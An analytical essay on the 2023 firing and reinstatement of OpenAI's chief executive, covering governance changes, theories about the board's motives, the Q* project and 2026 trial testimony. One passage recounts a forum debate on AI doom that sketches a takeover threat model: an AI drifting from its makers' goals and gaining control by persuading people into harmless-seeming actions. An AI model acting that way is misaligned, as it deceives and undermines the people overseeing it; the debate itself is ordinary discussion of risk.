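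The large number of signatures on the letter is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than it appears. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and employees expected to sell some of their shares in a planned sale that would have failed if the company collapsed. Some would presumably have stayed if the board had refused their demands, but the board would have needed a great many to do so.

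Predictions of a rival company were the most confident and the least accurate. schleck8 was "100 %" sure that Altman and Brockman would start something new, and others discussed how many billions it would be worth by Monday. Neither man founded a competitor, but Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Pachocki returned to OpenAI and succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

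### What users made of the board afterwards

A few commenters later reassessed their own earlier comments. fancyfredbot had written that the board must have had no choice and that it would be very surprising if the directors actually wanted to fire Altman. The user later called this "100% wrong" and added, "I am, as predicted, very surprised."

In a Hacker News thread looking back on the crisis, users were still arguing about why the firing had failed. One sympathised with people who thought they were about to destroy a company worth tens of billions of dollars and their life's greatest work. Another replied that the board should have told the public, or at least the employees, what Altman had done. A commenter also argued that OpenAI didn't depend on Altman to bring in money, since it already had the computers, the brand and the contracts.

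In the resignations thread, SpicyLemonZest had made the same complaint about secrecy, finding it hard to imagine a reason so sensitive that it was better to let people leave than to tell them. The criticism is fair, and it bears on control because the directors could fire Altman without the staff's consent but needed much of the staff to stay. A convincing explanation on the Friday might have kept them, but the board never gave one.

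### Control since 2023

The old directors gave way, but in return Altman and Brockman were left off the new board at first. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat that July.

Investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control of OpenAI since the firing, and the company then planned to end it. In April 2025, opponents including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed an open letter appealing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the plan. Fortune reported that twelve former employees had already asked to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. OpenAI dropped the plan in May and said the nonprofit would keep control.

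OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was a compromise. The subsidiary lost its profit cap and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general, those directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

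In 2026 the Foundation owns 22.5 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 23.3 percent, while employees and other investors own 54.2 percent. The Foundation therefore controls the company through special rights to appoint directors, and the investors cannot outvote it.

The long fight over these rights is good evidence that formal control was real. If the staff could always defeat it, investors would not have cared about it, and the attorneys general would have had little to bargain over. But the rights constrain the company's management only to the extent that directors are willing to use them, and Altman sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect.

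## Explanations of the firing: fear of AI, effective altruism and Q*

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example, so Hacker News users guessed at what he had done. Many thought his commercial ambitions had conflicted with the fears of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Others blamed effective altruists on the board. Five days after the firing, news of a research project called Q* suggested that a discovery had frightened people inside the company.

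### Altman against Sutskever

The first evidence of a split came from tweets by the journalist Kara Swisher, which Slashdot collected in *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* Her sources described a conflict between the profit-seeking direction under Altman and a more cautious nonprofit side. They saw the November 6 developer conference, where Altman presented consumer products, as the moment he pushed "too far, too fast". In *The Atlantic*, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel soon described deep disagreements over the same issue, and Willison (2023) thought their article strongly supported this explanation.

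Users in the firing thread added their own theories. OpenAI had promised computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and the products it launched at the conference then overloaded its service. One user guessed, without evidence, that the company had made up the shortfall with computers meant for Sutskever's team. Another pointed to a scientific dispute between Altman, who had said that large language models would not be enough to reach AGI, and Sutskever, who thought their underlying design, the transformer, could do it with some changes. Someone replied that any healthy research company has disagreements like this, and that OpenAI could fund both approaches.

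A more serious objection was that a disagreement over direction doesn't explain why the board accused Altman of dishonesty. One user wrote that companies usually handle such disagreements politely, by announcing months ahead that the chief executive will retire to spend more time with his family. Another recalled that Travis Kalanick officially "resigned" from Uber in 2017 and kept his board seat until 2019. But OpenAI's directors published their accusation while the stock market was still open and gave Microsoft only minutes' notice. This user inferred that Altman had done something possibly criminal to train better models, and that the board wanted to "disavow all knowledge". Later testimony about the firing gives no evidence of this.

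Several users assumed that the board's lawyers would have allowed the accusation only if it was solid, because Altman could sue. Others answered that American law makes it very hard for a public figure to win a defamation case. Altman would have had to prove that the statement was false and that the directors knew this or recklessly ignored the truth. The harsh wording was therefore weaker evidence of a scandal than many users thought.

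Most people in this argument treated the disagreement over OpenAI's direction and the charge of dishonesty as rival explanations. One user suggested that both could be true if Altman had withheld facts to keep the board from deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI, because he would then have misled the directors about the question they were there to judge.

### Does AI doom need a mechanism?

Users also argued about whether fears like those attributed to Sutskever made sense. One user dismissed predictions of both doom and "nirvana" as dogma that nobody could substantiate. Another suggested that fear of AI was like fear of nuclear war, which many experts thought possible and terrible although it had never happened.

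Someone replied that nuclear war had a simple mechanism, and that people had already seen each part of it work. Countries had built the bombs and the missiles. In 1914 a political crisis had escalated into a world war, and in the Second World War bombing had destroyed whole cities. Experts only had to put these parts together. By contrast, the user wrote, "There is no mechanistic model behind AI doom scenarios", and concluded that governments should leave researchers alone until somebody had solid principles to show them. The user added that if a criminal used AI to design a plague, defenders would use their own AI to design a vaccine.

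A defender of the doomers answered with chess. If you play Magnus Carlsen, you can't say which moves will beat you, but you can be fairly sure that you will lose, even if he starts a pawn down. The defender then gave two reasons to expect a contest with AI at all:

- Nobody knows how to make an AI keep its makers' goals in situations unlike its training. Evolution had the same problem with humans, who invented contraception.
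- Humans took control of the planet because they were the most intelligent species, and other animals now live or die as humans choose.

As for a mechanism, the defender expected a superintelligent AI to work mainly by persuading people to do things that seemed harmless or sensible.

The chess analogy shows that you can predict a defeat without predicting the moves. But we trust the prediction about Carlsen because he has beaten many people, and because the rules of chess make the players opponents. In 2023 nobody had seen an AI with a comparable record against humanity, and the dispute was partly about whether an AI would be an opponent. The case for doom therefore depends on the defender's two reasons, and the analogy adds little to them.

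The sceptic's position had problems too. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it while the plague spread. And if a disaster can happen only once, people who wait for proof of the mechanism may not get it until the disaster happens.

The defender also pointed out that most doomers were not worried about the language models then in use or in development. A director could therefore fear AGI and want OpenAI to slow down without thinking that ChatGPT was about to hurt anyone.

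### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes existential risk. People who blamed EA for the firing often treated three claims as one: that some directors had ties to the movement, that its ideas influenced them, and that the movement directed the firing.

Two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman had ties to effective altruism (EA). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close links to EA, gained a seat on OpenAI's board by funding the organisation when it was still purely a nonprofit. That seat later went to Helen Toner, according to a passage from the blog *Astral Codex Ten* reproduced on the wiki page *Tasha McCauley*. The blogger did not know how McCauley had got her seat, but she was also on the board of a British EA charity. Adam D'Angelo had never explicitly identified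 with the movement. Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, said he believed in effective altruism.

The main evidence for the influence of EA ideas was a remark by Toner. When Altman's executives warned that the board's actions could destroy the company, Toner replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". In a thread about a newspaper report on the board's feud, one user called this "Corporate suicidal ideation". Another asked how destroying OpenAI could help it create AI that benefits humanity. Several said that competitors would take its place, as other countries would have built the atomic bomb without Los Alamos.

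Toner's defenders quoted OpenAI's charter, under which the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". One found it strange to attack Toner for upholding a document that every employee and investor could have read. Another explained that commercial success attracts money and competitors, which speeds up the race that safety advocates fear.

These replies weaken the case for EA influence, because someone who had never heard of the movement could have reached Toner's conclusion from the charter. The remark also came during the weekend after the firing, so it helps explain why the directors held out against the staff but is poor evidence of why they fired Altman.

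The vote count weakens the claim that EA directed the firing. The board needed four votes, and only two of the directors who cast them had known ties to the movement. One user suspected that Toner planned to hand OpenAI to Anthropic and wrote, "It all makes sense." The remaining directors did meet Anthropic about a merger, as Sutskever confirmed in court in 2026, but only after they had fired Altman. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea.

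Users were often contemptuous. In the thread about the feud they wrote of "ideological zealots" and an "AI priesthood", and one described EA as a set of just-so stories "with a veneer of math". A user in the firing thread compared the new leadership to Greenpeace running nuclear power. The opposing camp was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. One self-described accelerationist created an account that day to say that America might stifle AI as it had stifled space exploration. But another user, faced with a choice between e/acc and caution, took the conservative side "for the first time in my life".

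### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean their promises. It focused on costly signals, which are actions with too great a downside for someone who is bluffing. A user compared such a signal to buying a diamond ring before proposing.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the paper's examples. Toner and her colleagues credited OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's risks, which created an expectation that it would do the same for later models. But they thought the company's other actions had drowned out this signal, and listed criticisms of its launches. They praised Anthropic for delaying its model Claude, but noted that it had buried the explanation in a long document that hardly anyone noticed. The paper treated Anthropic more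 favorably, but Hacker News users who had heard only that Toner attacked OpenAI and praised a competitor were missing much of the argument.

Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. Senior leaders then discussed removing Toner from the board. Some users found this reasonable. They argued that any chief executive would object if a director publicly praised a competitor, and that Toner should have gone to Altman first. Others replied that Altman worked for the board and should not discipline its members, especially at a nonprofit that had appointed independent directors to supervise him.

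One user thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. The six directors had been unable to agree on new members. Without her, Altman and Brockman would need only Sutskever's support to have three of the five votes. They could then fill the empty seats with allies, leaving nobody to check Altman. Another user concluded that each side had been trying to remove the other and that the independent directors "got to a majority before Sam did". This would explain their haste, since the plan would collapse if one of them changed sides.

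Later reports support part of this theory. According to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*, which relayed a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2023, some directors felt that Altman had lied to them in his efforts concerning a board member. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the 2026 trial, says the alleged lie was that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. If removing Toner took four of the six votes, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could not have done it alone, and convincing a fourth director that McCauley agreed would have been useful.

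### Q*

Hacker News users suggested that a discovery had caused the firing before any newspaper reported such a discovery. In the firing thread, they discussed whether OpenAI had made a single advance that its product managers wanted to release and its safety staff thought insane. One user doubted it, arguing that an AI capable of anything so dramatic would be far ahead of everything else, and that OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for even a few days.

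Reuters's report of November 22 was more modest. Two people familiar with the matter said that before the board fired Altman, several researchers had written to it about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* noted that Reuters could not obtain a copy of the letter. A single unnamed source said that Q* could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students.

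Reuters had reported that Mira Murati told staff the letter had prompted the board's decision, but an OpenAI spokesperson quickly rejected this account of her message in a statement to The Verge (*A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI*, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reports that a source also told The Verge the board had never received such a letter. The anonymous sources may all have been honest, because researchers could have written a letter that never reached the directors, but such a letter can't have been why the directors acted. Two people who knew the project told *The Atlantic* that Q* was real and worked on mathematics, but doubted that it was a breakthrough worth panicking about.

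With so few facts, people tried to work out the method from the name. Language Log's *Q* = Q + A* ?* discussed a popular guess, that Q* combined two well-known techniques. In Q-learning, a program estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. After each action, it moves its old estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The other technique, A*, searches for the cheapest route to a goal. It adds the cost of each partial route so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and always extends the route with the lowest total.

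A mathematical system could plausibly use both Q-learning and A*, with learned values determining which lines of reasoning it pursues. But this guess was based only on the name Q*. Researchers already write Q* for the best possible values in Q-learning, so the asterisk may have nothing to do with A*.

The Q* project itself turned out to matter. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Sequoia Capital described o1 as the product of Project Strawberry in an interview with the researcher Noam Brown, who said the path to it "was never clear" and that much of the earlier research had failed. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a few years after such models had struggled with grade-school sums, according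 to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

So the researchers who were excited by a model doing children's arithmetic had good judgement. Their excitement still doesn't connect Q* to the firing.

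### What the directors and executives said later

Toner first said that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. In May 2024 she gave examples on a podcast, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* quoted her as also accusing him of repeatedly giving inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so that the directors could not tell how well these were working.

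OpenAI answered by citing an outside review of the firing that the law firm WilmerHale had carried out for the company. WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so the reasoning is hard to check. But the conclusion is closer to Toner's account than the company's reply suggests, because a director who thinks the chief executive gives false answers about safety has lost trust in him, even if no particular product is dangerous.

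In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he had compiled a document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had said in an earlier deposition that it was 52 pages long. His testimony weakens the Q* theory, since a letter written shortly before the firing can't have started a process that was already a year old.

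Toner told the court that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quoted her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her account counts against the idea that effective altruists directed the firing, because it says that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the process.

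Murati, who ran the company for two days after the firing, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told the board and worried about weak oversight when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs for the board.

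Safety therefore did play a part in the firing. The directors thought the technology would become more dangerous and that they could not supervise it through Altman, because they doubted his word. Sutskever made the same connection when he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Most users had imagined safety playing a different part, but the directors described no discovery that terrified them.

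These witnesses had reasons to justify themselves. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging it. His memos are stronger evidence than anyone's memory because he wrote them before the firing. According to Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks*, journalists at *The New Yorker* reviewed the memos and found that one opened with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying".

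Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board," ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk had sued over the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to the directors who fired him.
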